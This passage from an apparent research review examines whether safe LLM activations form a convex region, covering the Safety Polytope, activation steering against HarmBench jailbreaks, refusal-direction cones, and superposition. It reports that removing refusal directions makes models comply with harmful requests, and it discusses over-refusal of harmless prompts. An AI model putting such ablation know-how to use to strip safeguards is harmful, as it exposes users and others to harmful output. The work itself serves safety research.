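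A limit on averages also does not guarantee that every answer is safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although half of its answers are unsafe. In their experiments, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

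The Safety Polytope checks each activation separately, which is stricter and therefore a practical advantage. But the convexity it relies on is then unproven. The method also assumes linear costs. Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumption loses no generality when there are finitely many states and actions, because the features can be counts of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An activation with a few thousand entries can't hold such counts for every possible text. Whether safe activations fill a convex region is therefore an empirical question, and the theory mainly makes the idea reasonable to try.

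### The concept encoder and the safe set

The training data are pairs of requests and answers, with each answer labeled as harmful or not. The researchers run the model on each pair, record the activation at one layer for every token, and copy the answer's label to all of its tokens. An activation therefore counts as unsafe if it comes from an answer that was harmful as a whole, even if the token is a harmless "Sure" at the start.

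This labeling helps with steering because the facets can be trained to detect a harmful answer before the harmful part appears. It also limits how accurate any boundary can be. If a harmful and a harmless answer produce nearly the same state in their opening words, that state appears in the data with both labels, and no region of any shape will classify both correctly.

A small network called the concept encoder then turns each activation h into a feature vector:

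f = ReLU(Wh + c)

Here W and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. A penalty on the size of the features keeps most of them at zero. The encoder has a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder, but it doesn't have to preserve enough information to reconstruct h.

The safe set consists of the activations whose features satisfy φₖᵀf ≤ ξₖ for every facet k from 1 to K. The vector φₖ gives the weight of each feature for that facet, and ξₖ is the facet's threshold. Chen and colleagues write all K inequalities together as φᵀf ≤ ξ.

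### How the facets are learned

To learn φ and ξ, Chen and colleagues adapt the Convex Polytope Machine, a general-purpose classifier that Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, tested on handwritten digits, news articles and malicious web addresses. It gives each point a score for each facet, sₖ = φₖᵀf − ξₖ, which is positive if the point violates the facet. The training loss treats the two classes differently:

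loss = Σ over safe points Σₖ max(0, m + sₖ) + Σ over unsafe points max(0, m − s_z)

Here m is a margin, and z is the facet the algorithm assigns the unsafe point to, usually the one with the highest score. A safe point has to satisfy every facet's constraint by at least m, and the loss adds up its shortfalls. An unsafe point only has to violate the constraint of its assigned facet by at least m. Other terms keep the weights small and spread the unsafe points over the facets.

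The square from the introduction is a small example. Its facets are x ≤ 1, −x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and −y ≤ 1, the features are x and y, and the margin is 0.5.

| Point | Label | Scores on the four facets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | safe | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | safe | −0.2, −1.8, −1, −1 | 0.3 |
| (2, 0) | unsafe | 1, −3, −1, −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1.2) | unsafe | −1, −1, 0.2, −2.2 | 0.3 |

The point (0.8, 0) is inside the square but too close to its right side, so training pushes that side out. The point (0, 1.2) is outside but too close to the top side, so training pulls that side down.

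The polytope encloses only one class. Kantchelian and colleagues note that swapping the labels gives a different classifier once there are two or more facets, so the decision to enclose the safe points is an assumption about the data. The learned region is convex in feature space whatever the data look like, so its convexity is not evidence that the safe region is convex. That hypothesis has to be judged by the errors the polytope makes.

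Assigning unsafe points to facets is the difficult part of training. If the assignment were fixed, each facet would be an ordinary linear classifier that separates its own unsafe points from all the safe ones. Kantchelian and colleagues found that training often got stuck with nearly all the points assigned to a few facets and the rest unused. They measure how evenly the points are spread using entropy, which is zero when one facet has every point and highest when all facets have equal shares. When the entropy falls too low, their algorithm assigns new points to less used facets. The Safety Polytope also encourages an even spread.

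Several facets can be useful even when one hyperplane separates the data perfectly. Suppose that the only safe point is (0, 0) and the unsafe points are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The best single line is y = 0.5, which is 0.5 from each point. With two facets, each line only has to separate the origin from one unsafe point. Those two points are about 3.16 apart, so the line can be about 1.58 from each. Kantchelian and colleagues use a similar picture to argue that linear separability in a high-dimensional space is less impressive than it sounds, because the margin may be tiny and new points may easily fall on the wrong side. So if a polytope classifies new data better than a hyperplane, that doesn't imply that the two classes are linearly inseparable.

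### Moving a state back inside

The Safety Polytope also steers the model while it writes. If an activation h satisfies all the facets, it stays as it is. Otherwise the method looks for a replacement h′ that solves

minimize ‖h′ − h‖ subject to φₖᵀf(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k.

In the square, (2, 0) moves to the right side at (1, 0), while (2, 2) violates two facets and moves to the corner at (1, 1). Activation capping does the same for a single half-space, where a short formula gives the new point. With many facets and an encoder in between, Chen and colleagues have to search for h′ by gradient descent, reducing the violations while staying close to h. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike training a model against polytope probes.

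The search is slow. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured about 191 milliseconds per steered token on the small Qwen2-1.5B model with 100 search steps, and 140 milliseconds with one step. Their own method needed 2.4 milliseconds.

Convexity matters for steering as well as for detection, because a closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given h. A nonconvex set can have several. If the safe set is |h| ≥ 1, for example, the state h = 0 has two nearest safe points, −1 and 1, and a search for the nearest safe point may end at either one or get stuck between them.

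### Results against jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three open chat models with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and automated attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B. Performance on standard tests such as MMLU stayed about the same.

Nearly all of Qwen2's remaining 11.81% average attack success rate comes from one attack method, which still succeeded every time, while the others almost never succeeded. A polytope that fits the data well on average can evidently still leave a gap that one kind of attack reliably exploits.

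On Ministral, the steered model sometimes produced incoherent text, so part of the drop to 3.25% may reflect incoherence rather than safety. The edit may have moved some activations to points that satisfy every facet but never occur in normal use. Such points can be inside the polytope because there were no training examples there from which the facets could be fitted to exclude them.

Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 60 facets on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled with 14 kinds of harm. The defense stopped improving at around 20 to 30 facets, and classification accuracy leveled off at 30 to 40.

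Chen and colleagues also found that individual facets specialized in different kinds of harm, although training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". This fits the idea of one half-space per kind of harm, and it makes the polytope easier to inspect, since the violated facet hints at what is wrong with an answer. However, the training procedure encourages different facets to exclude different unsafe points, so some specialization would be likely whenever different harms form different clusters, whether or not the safe region is convex.

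Tran and colleagues later re-ran the Safety Polytope with a stricter data split, training it on attacks for 320 harmful behaviors from HarmBench and testing it on 80 others. They also tested their own method, BarrierSteer, which replaces the flat boundaries with curved ones. The figures are average attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Chen and colleagues: undefended | Polytope | Tran and colleagues: undefended | Polytope | Curved boundaries |
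|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92 | 0.26 | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77 | 3.25 | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57 | 11.81 | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 |

In the re-run, the polytope did much worse on Ministral and did not help on Llama2, but it did better on Qwen2. The undefended rates also differ, so the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. On a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, the polytope lowered the rate from 19.50% to 8.00%. The re-run suggests that the polytope is useful on some models, but that the earlier near-perfect results on Llama2 and Ministral may depend a good deal on the test requests or implementation details.

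The side effects were mostly small. In the re-run, MMLU scores changed by less than half a percentage point on all four models, and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rose by at most about five points and fell on two models. The exception was GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where Qwen2's score dropped from 24.94% to 12.63%. Three quite different steering methods in the same comparison, including BarrierSteer, caused almost the same drop, so the shared setup may be the cause rather than the shape of the safe region.

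### Does a curved boundary do better?

If the safe region is a polytope, a classifier with a more flexible boundary should be only slightly more accurate than a polytope. Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network whose boundary can curve. On Llama2, the MLP classified 97.28% of the examples correctly, against 91.24% for the polytope. But steering with the MLP defended the model less well than steering with the polytope.

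The classification result counts against the polytope as a description of where the labeled safe states lie, since a different shape would have avoided about two thirds of its errors. The steering result concerns whether moving an activation to the classifier's safe side changes what the model writes. A flexible network may do worse than the polytope here because it often has directions in which a small change flips its classification without affecting the model's answer, and the search for the nearest "safe" point tends to find them. A facet of the polytope has the same weights everywhere, which makes such directions less likely.

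BarrierSteer's results are evidence against this view. Its five-layer MLPs steered much better than the polytope on every model, with about as many parameters and the same training data. Tran and colleagues attribute the improvement to the MLPs' curved boundaries. But BarrierSteer also uses a different steering rule, taken from control theory. Based on how the activation has moved since the previous token, the rule makes the smallest correction that keeps the activation from moving too quickly towards the boundary, or that brings it back if it has already crossed. Changing the polytope's steering strength did not make it perform as well as the MLPs, but other differences between the two rules could still explain the improvement.

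In another experiment, Tran and colleagues kept the steering rule fixed. They trained a separate boundary for each of 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, merged the boundaries, and measured how often Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to new prompts. The rate was 22.77% without steering, 0.86% with curved boundaries, and 2.89% with flat boundaries from linear probes. Curvature helped, but flat boundaries achieved about nine tenths of the reduction that curved ones did. The much larger gaps in the HarmBench comparison are probably due in large part to the steering rule.

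The distinction between flat and curved boundaries is also less sharp than it looks. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that a polytope classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer, which computes several linear scores and takes the highest. The Safety Polytope adds a ReLU encoder layer before this classifier. The boundary has flat faces in the encoder's feature space, but these faces can bend in the model's activation space.

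### The safe set need not be convex in raw activations

A bent boundary can even make the safe set non-convex. Suppose there is again a single coordinate h, and the encoder computes the two features ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If we add one facet with weights φ = (−1, −1) and threshold ξ = −1, the score φᵀf is −|h|, so the condition φᵀf ≤ −1 holds exactly when |h| ≥ 1.

| Activation h | Features | φᵀf | Verdict |
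|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 2) | −2 | safe |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | unsafe |
| 2 | (2, 0) | −2 | safe |

In activation space, the safe set consists of two separate pieces with an unsafe gap between them, even though there is only one facet and the encoder is as simple as possible. The safe set is still convex in feature space, where the midpoint of (0, 2) and (2, 0) is (1, 1), which scores −2 and is safe. But no activation has the features (1, 1), because at least one of the two features is always zero. The activation halfway between −2 and 2 has the features (0, 0).

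The example depends on the negative weights. Each ReLU feature is a convex function of h, and a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, so a facet without negative weights has a convex safe side in the raw activations too. A negative weight means that a state counts as safer when the feature is present. A refusal feature might well have a negative weight, since a state with that feature can contain a good deal of harmful content and still lead to a harmless answer.

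To test how much the encoder matters, Chen and colleagues removed it, so that the facets apply directly to h and the safe set is a true polytope in activation space. On Ministral, this version reduced the attack success rate only from 55.77% to 51.5%, while the version with the encoder reduced it to 1.7%. On Qwen2, the polytope did as well without the encoder as with it.

The Ministral experiment measures steering, which can fail even if the model's safe region is convex in raw activations. Training may have found poor facets because the concepts overlap in h. Or the facets may have classified the states correctly but pointed in directions that have little influence on the answer, as some of Bajwa and Poesio's probes did. Showing that the region is not convex would require finding unsafe activations inside the convex hull of the safe ones, or at least showing that no polytope trained on raw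 activations can classify them well. The success with the encoder is compatible with both a convex and a non-convex region in h.

There is some evidence for this view in small models. The result on Qwen2 without the encoder shows that a convex region in raw activations can be good enough for steering. The linear version of BarrierSteer supports this on the same model. Because its probes are linear, merging their boundaries with a smooth approximation of the minimum always gives a convex region, roughly a polytope with rounded corners. Steering towards that region reduced harmful answers from 22.77% to 2.89%. Neither experiment shows that every state inside the region is safe.

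### Two planes for most kinds of harm

The safe region may be simpler than a polytope with 20 to 30 facets. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails. With random starting directions on Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25, depending on the category. Many of the planes were redundant. For discrimination and violence, adding planes increased the number that each unsafe example violated, but accuracy stayed flat.

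Uehara and colleagues then replaced the concept encoder with a 16,384-feature sparse autoencoder. They grouped the unsafe examples into clusters in this feature space and started with one plane per cluster, facing its center. They chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. On Qwen3.5-9B, this gave two planes for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another. The remaining category has no result on the chat model. With two planes, accuracy ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons.

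These results suggest that a very simple region can be enough for one kind of harm in a well-chosen feature space. But the number of planes is "optimal" only by the silhouette score, which describes how the unsafe points cluster and does not use the safe points. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so the procedure could never have chosen one plane, and the sweep with random directions also started at two. The results therefore do not show whether a single hyperplane per category would have done as well.

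The number of planes also depends on which features are clustered, so it doesn't reflect safety alone. When Uehara and colleagues clustered the same model's activations without the autoencoder, after reducing them to 50 dimensions, only 6 of the 14 categories got two planes. Child abuse got 29 planes with an accuracy of 92.2%, compared with two planes and 95.7% with the autoencoder. For most other categories, accuracy was similar with and without the autoencoder.

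On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the simpler polytopes were slightly less accurate on average. The autoencoder gave two planes for 10 of the 14 categories, and the average accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best random starts. For child abuse, accuracy fell from 93.1% with five planes to 83.3% with two.

Two planes per category are also consistent with the 20 to 30 facets that Chen and colleagues needed, because their polytope has to exclude all 14 kinds of harm at once. Uehara and colleagues themselves used 36 constraints for a single classifier that covers every category.

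All of these accuracies come from English examples in the same dataset as the training data, without jailbreaks. Uehara and colleagues also ran a small moderation test with 482 prompts on Qwen2-1.5B. The polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% for the unprotected model to 84.1%, but the share of helpful requests that got through fell from 96.5% to 89.3%, so high accuracy on each BeaverTails category evidently does not guarantee a good filter.

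### A cone around the unsafe points

Uehara and colleagues also tried a shape that does not make the safe region convex. Each of their cone constraints has an apex a, an axis of unit length φ̂, and an opening angle α. A feature vector z is unsafe if

(z − a)ᵀφ̂ − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0,

which means that the direction from the apex to z differs from the axis by less than α. The idea is that examples of one kind of harm may point in similar directions from a common origin, in which case a cone can fit them more tightly than a half-space.

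This cone contains features of activations, unlike Wollschläger and colleagues' cones of interventions. It encloses the unsafe points, and the safe region is everything outside it. In two dimensions, if the apex is at the origin, the axis points along (1, 0), and α is 45°, then the points (2, 3) and (2, −3) are both safe because they lie about 56° from the axis. Their midpoint, (2, 0), is on the axis and therefore unsafe, so the safe region is not convex. If α is 90°, the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a half-space, whose outside is also a half-space. The cone thus includes the flat facet as a special case, and the learned angles show whether another shape fits the data better.

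The angles are mixed evidence. When Uehara and colleagues trained the axis and the angle together from the start, the angle tended to widen to 90°. They regard this as a failure of training, since a badly placed axis favors a wide cone, and they prevent it by fitting the axis first. With this schedule, the cones for child abuse and self-harm narrowed to around 50°, while most others ended between 70° and 90°. In the classifier for all 14 categories, where they trained everything together, 9 of the 36 cones became half-spaces.

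That classifier reached an accuracy of 95.6% with cones and 94.0% with flat facets. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to the lengths of its weight vectors, which ranged from 4.9 to 17.3, so some facets counted for more than others during training. The cones use axes of unit length. The difference in accuracy therefore may not be evidence that the safe region is non-convex. With separate classifiers for each category, the cones' advantage largely disappeared. On the Qwen3.5-9B chat model, 12 categories had results for both shapes when training started from the autoencoder's directions. The cone was more accurate in five, the polytope in five, and they tied in two.

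## The view that refusal has several directions and safety a curved boundary

There is fairly strong evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction. This doesn't imply that the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved, and the direct evidence for a curved boundary is much weaker.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction r to have two properties. Adding αr to the activations must make the model more likely to refuse as α grows. Removing r by directional ablation must make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its answers to harmless ones.

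The researchers searched for such directions directly instead of averaging activations. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing one of these directions raised the attack success rate from at most 9% to between 54% and 80%. It did less damage than removing the difference-in-means direction. For example, the largest Qwen model's TruthfulQA score fell from 70.8 to 67.9, compared with about 63 when the difference-in-means direction was removed. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test may come from other things the averages picked up.

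Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cones of refusal directions. An N-dimensional cone contains all nonzero combinations of N perpendicular unit vectors with non-negative weights, and every direction in it should have both properties. Negative weights could cancel the effect, because they subtract one refusal direction while adding another.

The researchers tested each cone by removing 256 directions drawn from it, one per run. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but the larger cones contained more directions that had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions did clearly worse once the cone had five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one). Causing refusals was easier than removing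 them, and most directions caused refusals even in the larger cones.

### A cone does not rule out a flat boundary

These cones contain interventions, not safe activations. If a cone has several dimensions, more than one direction controls refusal, but a single flat boundary could still separate refusing from complying.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever x + y > 1.5. A harmless request lies at (0, 0) and a harmful one at (1, 1), so the model correctly answers the first and refuses the second. The table shows what happens when an experimenter removes a unit direction from the harmful request, or adds twice that direction to the harmless one.

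| Direction | Harmful request after removal | x + y | Harmless request after addition | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1.41, 1.41) | 2.83 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.41, −1.41) | 0 |

The first three directions have both properties, and so does every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1). These directions form a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though the boundary is a single line. The last direction lies outside the cone and has no effect on refusal.

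The example also suggests why larger cones are weaker. Removing (1, 0) halves the harmful request's score. If the score were spread evenly over five coordinates, removing one would lower it by only a fifth, and the model might still refuse.

The direction that must be removed to stop a refusal can also differ between requests. If another harmful request lies at (2, 0), removing (1, 0) stops the refusal but removing (0, 1) does not. Wollschläger and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. Trying a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and keeping the best one for each request worked better than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction removed. The advantage disappeared with many attempts.

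Refuting a flat boundary would require a set of activations that lead to refusals and a set that lead to answers, with no hyperplane able to separate the two. Experiments with cones do not test whether such sets exist. The evidence mostly favors a flat boundary between harmful and harmless requests, since Llorente-Saguer found them nearly linearly separable, including in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

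### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If directions r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation does not change its component along r in that layer. It can still change that component in later layers, because they can mix the two directions. Suppose an activation has coordinates (x, y) and the next layer adds max(0, y) to x. The activation (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1). If an experimenter first removes the direction (0, 1), the activation becomes (1, 0), and the next layer leaves it unchanged. Removing y therefore lowers x after the next layer from 2 to 1.

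Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then removed one direction and measured how similar the activations for 128 harmful requests were to the other direction. In the later layers, removing either direction reduced the activations' similarity to the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other in any layer. In practice, they applied this to the first 90% of layers. They found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of each other and of the difference-in-means direction. Each additional direction tended to be weaker, but all of them worked much better than random vectors.

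Removing several of these directions from Gemma 2 2B at once had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that refusal in this model has several partly separate causes.

But separate causes can still contribute to one decision. Two coordinates can pass through the network without affecting each other and then be added into a single score, as in the example with x + y > 1.5. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimized all their directions for the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

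### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

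In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53° to 66°), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Chance differences between samples can't explain these angles, because directions from separate samples of the same category had similarities of 0.95 or more. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

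Yet these directions had broadly similar effects when the researchers steered with them. The main results use such strong steering that the models refuse almost everything, so the directions could hardly have looked different. Weaker steering is more informative. These are some of the results for Gemma, with the percentage of prompts refused among those that call for refusal, followed by the percentage among harmless ones:

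| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |

At the same strength, the safety directions cause many more refusals of harmless prompts. But the direction for treating the model as a person has almost exactly the same effect at strength 60 as the crime direction has at strength 30, so most of the difference is in the strength required. The trade-offs are not identical, since the advice direction causes more refusals of harmless prompts than the crime direction for the same 98%.

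A shared component would explain why different directions behave so similarly. Suppose each category's direction is (c + uᵢ)/√2, where c is a unit vector common to all categories and the uᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to c and to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of (c·c)/2 = 0.5, about what the researchers measured. If the model refuses whenever the component along c is large enough, steering along any of these directions will cross the same flat boundary.

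Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found evidence of a shared component. For each category, they ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active for refused prompts than for answered ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000, depending on the layer, were the same in all 11 categories. This overlap may be somewhat inflated because most categories shared the same harmless prompts. An autoencoder also uses only a few features at a time, so the top 1,000 for a single token position may include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

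The remaining features seem to affect how the model refuses. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals of harmful prompts treated the request as unclear. One of these prompts asked how to steal from an old lady. When they steered it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all its refusals cited the limits of an AI. The pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B.

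In Gemma, removing any one category's direction made the model stop refusing at most 14% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing one direction built from all 11 categories did so for 81%. This is consistent with the categories sharing a component that a broad sample captures better. However, Wollschläger and colleagues removed a difference-in-means direction for harmful requests from the same model and reached an attack success rate of 79%. The low figures for single categories may therefore be due in large part to the small samples or to the choice of layer and token.

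### Harmfulness and refusal as separate coordinates

The difference between recognizing harm and refusing matters more for the shape of a safe region than the differences between kinds of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared harmful requests that a model answers with harmless ones that it refuses. The activations for these requests clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the request, and by refusal at the end of the prompt.

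Steering a harmless request along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction makes the model refuse. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question after the request, asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

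The result for harmfulness is convincing, because the edit that normally causes a refusal produces an affirmative answer here. The result for refusal is harder to interpret. A reader of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Steering would also produce "No" if it simply promoted negative words, so the answer doesn't show that the model's judgment stayed the same. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, and that without the two fixed options the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines.

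The separation can help detect harmful requests. A detector based on the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2 caught 75% of those that used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

It also provides perhaps the best argument against a flat boundary. Let x be the harmfulness of a request as the model represents it, and let y be the model's tendency to refuse, with zero as the threshold for both. The model behaves well if it refuses harmful requests (x and y both positive) and answers harmless ones (both negative). The other two quarters of the plane contain harmful answers and needless refusals. This is the XOR pattern from the introduction. No line can separate the two classes, and neither class is convex.

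If needless refusals also count as safe, only the quarter of the plane where the model answers harmful requests is unsafe. The safe region still isn't convex. The point (3, 1) is a refused harmful request and (−1, −3) is an answered harmless one, but their midpoint (1, −1) is a harmful request that the model answers. The unsafe region is convex in this plane, whereas the Safety Polytope assumes that the safe region is.

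Nobody seems to have measured this shape in a real model, and it might not appear. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness and refusal at different tokens, so x and y may not both be available in one activation. A model might also have a third direction that tracks harmful compliance, in which case a hyperplane would be enough. And if harmfulness and refusal nearly always agree, most activations lie in two opposite quadrants, and the other two may contain too few to affect tests on ordinary requests. Chua and colleagues try to produce this agreement by training models to keep the two directions coupled in both the prompt and the answer.

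### What plots of activations can show

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue more directly that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless instructions in six models with up to about 3 billion parameters, then used three methods to reduce the activations to a few dimensions. One method, principal component analysis (PCA), is linear and keeps the directions with the most variance. The others, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighboring points close together.

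For each plot, the researchers calculated a score that compares distances within the two classes to distances between them. A score of 0 means the classes overlap completely, and −1 already indicates very strong separation. The nonlinear methods did better in all six models. In Qwen2-1.5B, for example, the best scores were −0.44 with PCA, −0.71 with t-SNE and −0.89 with UMAP.

These scores are weak evidence for a curved boundary. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard the direction that separates the classes. Suppose x and y vary randomly between −10 and 10, while z is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A two-dimensional PCA plot would drop z and show the classes mixed together, although the plane z = 0 separates them perfectly. t-SNE and UMAP tend to produce compact clusters because of how they arrange neighbors, and the distances between clusters in their plots can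 be misleading.

Hildebrandt and colleagues did not train a linear probe on the original activations, which would have been a more direct test. If the two classes form compact clusters that lie far apart, a hyperplane should separate them easily. The labels also describe the requests, not whether the models refused them. The plots do suggest that harmful requests form several subgroups in some layers and that the classes separate early in Qwen2 and gradually in Llama, but neither finding requires a curved boundary.

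### What superposition does to a boundary

Superposition can make a boundary inaccurate even if every feature is a direction. Suppose a model stores three features in a plane as the unit vectors A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The obvious way to detect A is to take the dot product of the activation with A, which is the activation's first coordinate.

| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Is A active? |
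|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | no |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | yes |
| A, with B three times as strong | (−0.5, 2.6) | −0.5 | yes |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | yes |

A threshold of 0.25 classifies the first four rows correctly but misses A in the last two. A threshold of −0.75 detects A whenever it is active, but it also gives false positives when only B is active or when nothing is active.

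A better boundary can fix some of these errors. If no more than two features are active at once, A is inactive exactly when the activation lies in the 120° sector between B and C. That sector is the intersection of two half-planes, so if A stands for harm, the safe region is a polytope with two facets, and the fifth row correctly falls outside it. But no boundary can fix the last row, because its activation is the same as when no feature is active.

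In a real model, the directions are much closer to perpendicular, but there are more of them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates the superposition hypothesis with a bound δ on the overlap between the unit vectors of different features. If k other features are active with strength 1, the reading for A can be off by up to kδ in either direction. With δ = 0.05 and 20 other features active, the error could be as large as the feature itself, though errors with different signs usually cancel in part.

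### The polytope lens

Networks can limit this interference with nonlinear steps such as ReLU. In the example above, a ReLU neuron that reads A turns the −0.5 it gets from B into zero. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that one should therefore describe a network by the regions these steps create, as well as by directions.

Each ReLU neuron in a layer is active on one side of a hyperplane and inactive on the other. The neurons divide the input space into cells, each with its own pattern of active and inactive neurons. Later layers divide these cells further, and their boundaries can bend where they cross earlier ones. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that every cell is a convex polytope, because each pattern in a network with N neurons is equivalent to 2N linear inequalities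 on the input. Within a cell, the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

A behavior that depends on a threshold on the output therefore occupies a convex piece of each cell, but the pieces need not form a convex region. Four ReLU neurons are enough to produce the XOR pattern:

s = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)

The two diagonals cut the plane into four cells, and s is linear in each.

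| Cell | s | Part where s > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (x > \|y\|) | 2y | upper half |
| Top (y > \|x\|) | 2x | right half |
| Left (x < −\|y\|) | −2y | lower half |
| Bottom (y < −\|x\|) | −2x | left half |

The four parts together form two opposite quarters of the plane, where x and y have the same sign. If the model behaves safely when s > 0, the safe region is a union of four convex pieces but is not itself convex.

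Unlike these cells, the Safety Polytope is a single polytope with a few dozen facets that researchers fit to labeled data. The cells come from the network's own weights, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Neighboring cells differ by only one neuron and usually treat activations similarly, so Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby cells. They also expect that distant regions can have similar meanings, which would make the region for a behavior even less likely to be convex.

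They tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the first of them also on GPT-2:

- Small regions should have a single meaning. In both InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters of nearby activations did, and so did clusters based only on which neurons were active. However, many directions also kept one meaning across cells, which supports the simpler linear view.
- Cell boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, and the effect was absent in an untrained network. But the difference was small, although it grew in later layers.
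- When one scales an activation up or down, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true, because the class often changed at large scales where there were few boundaries.

None of these experiments involved safety. The lens also fits modern language models only approximately, because attention and many common activation functions are smooth. It explains how a network could have a non-convex safe region, but a network with a huge number of cells can still separate two behaviors with a hyperplane. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the added complexity is worthwhile if models mostly use linear representations.

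### Features with more than one dimension

Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature, because each can vary without the other. The days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle, seem to form an irreducible one. The researchers edited these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that the models use them to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

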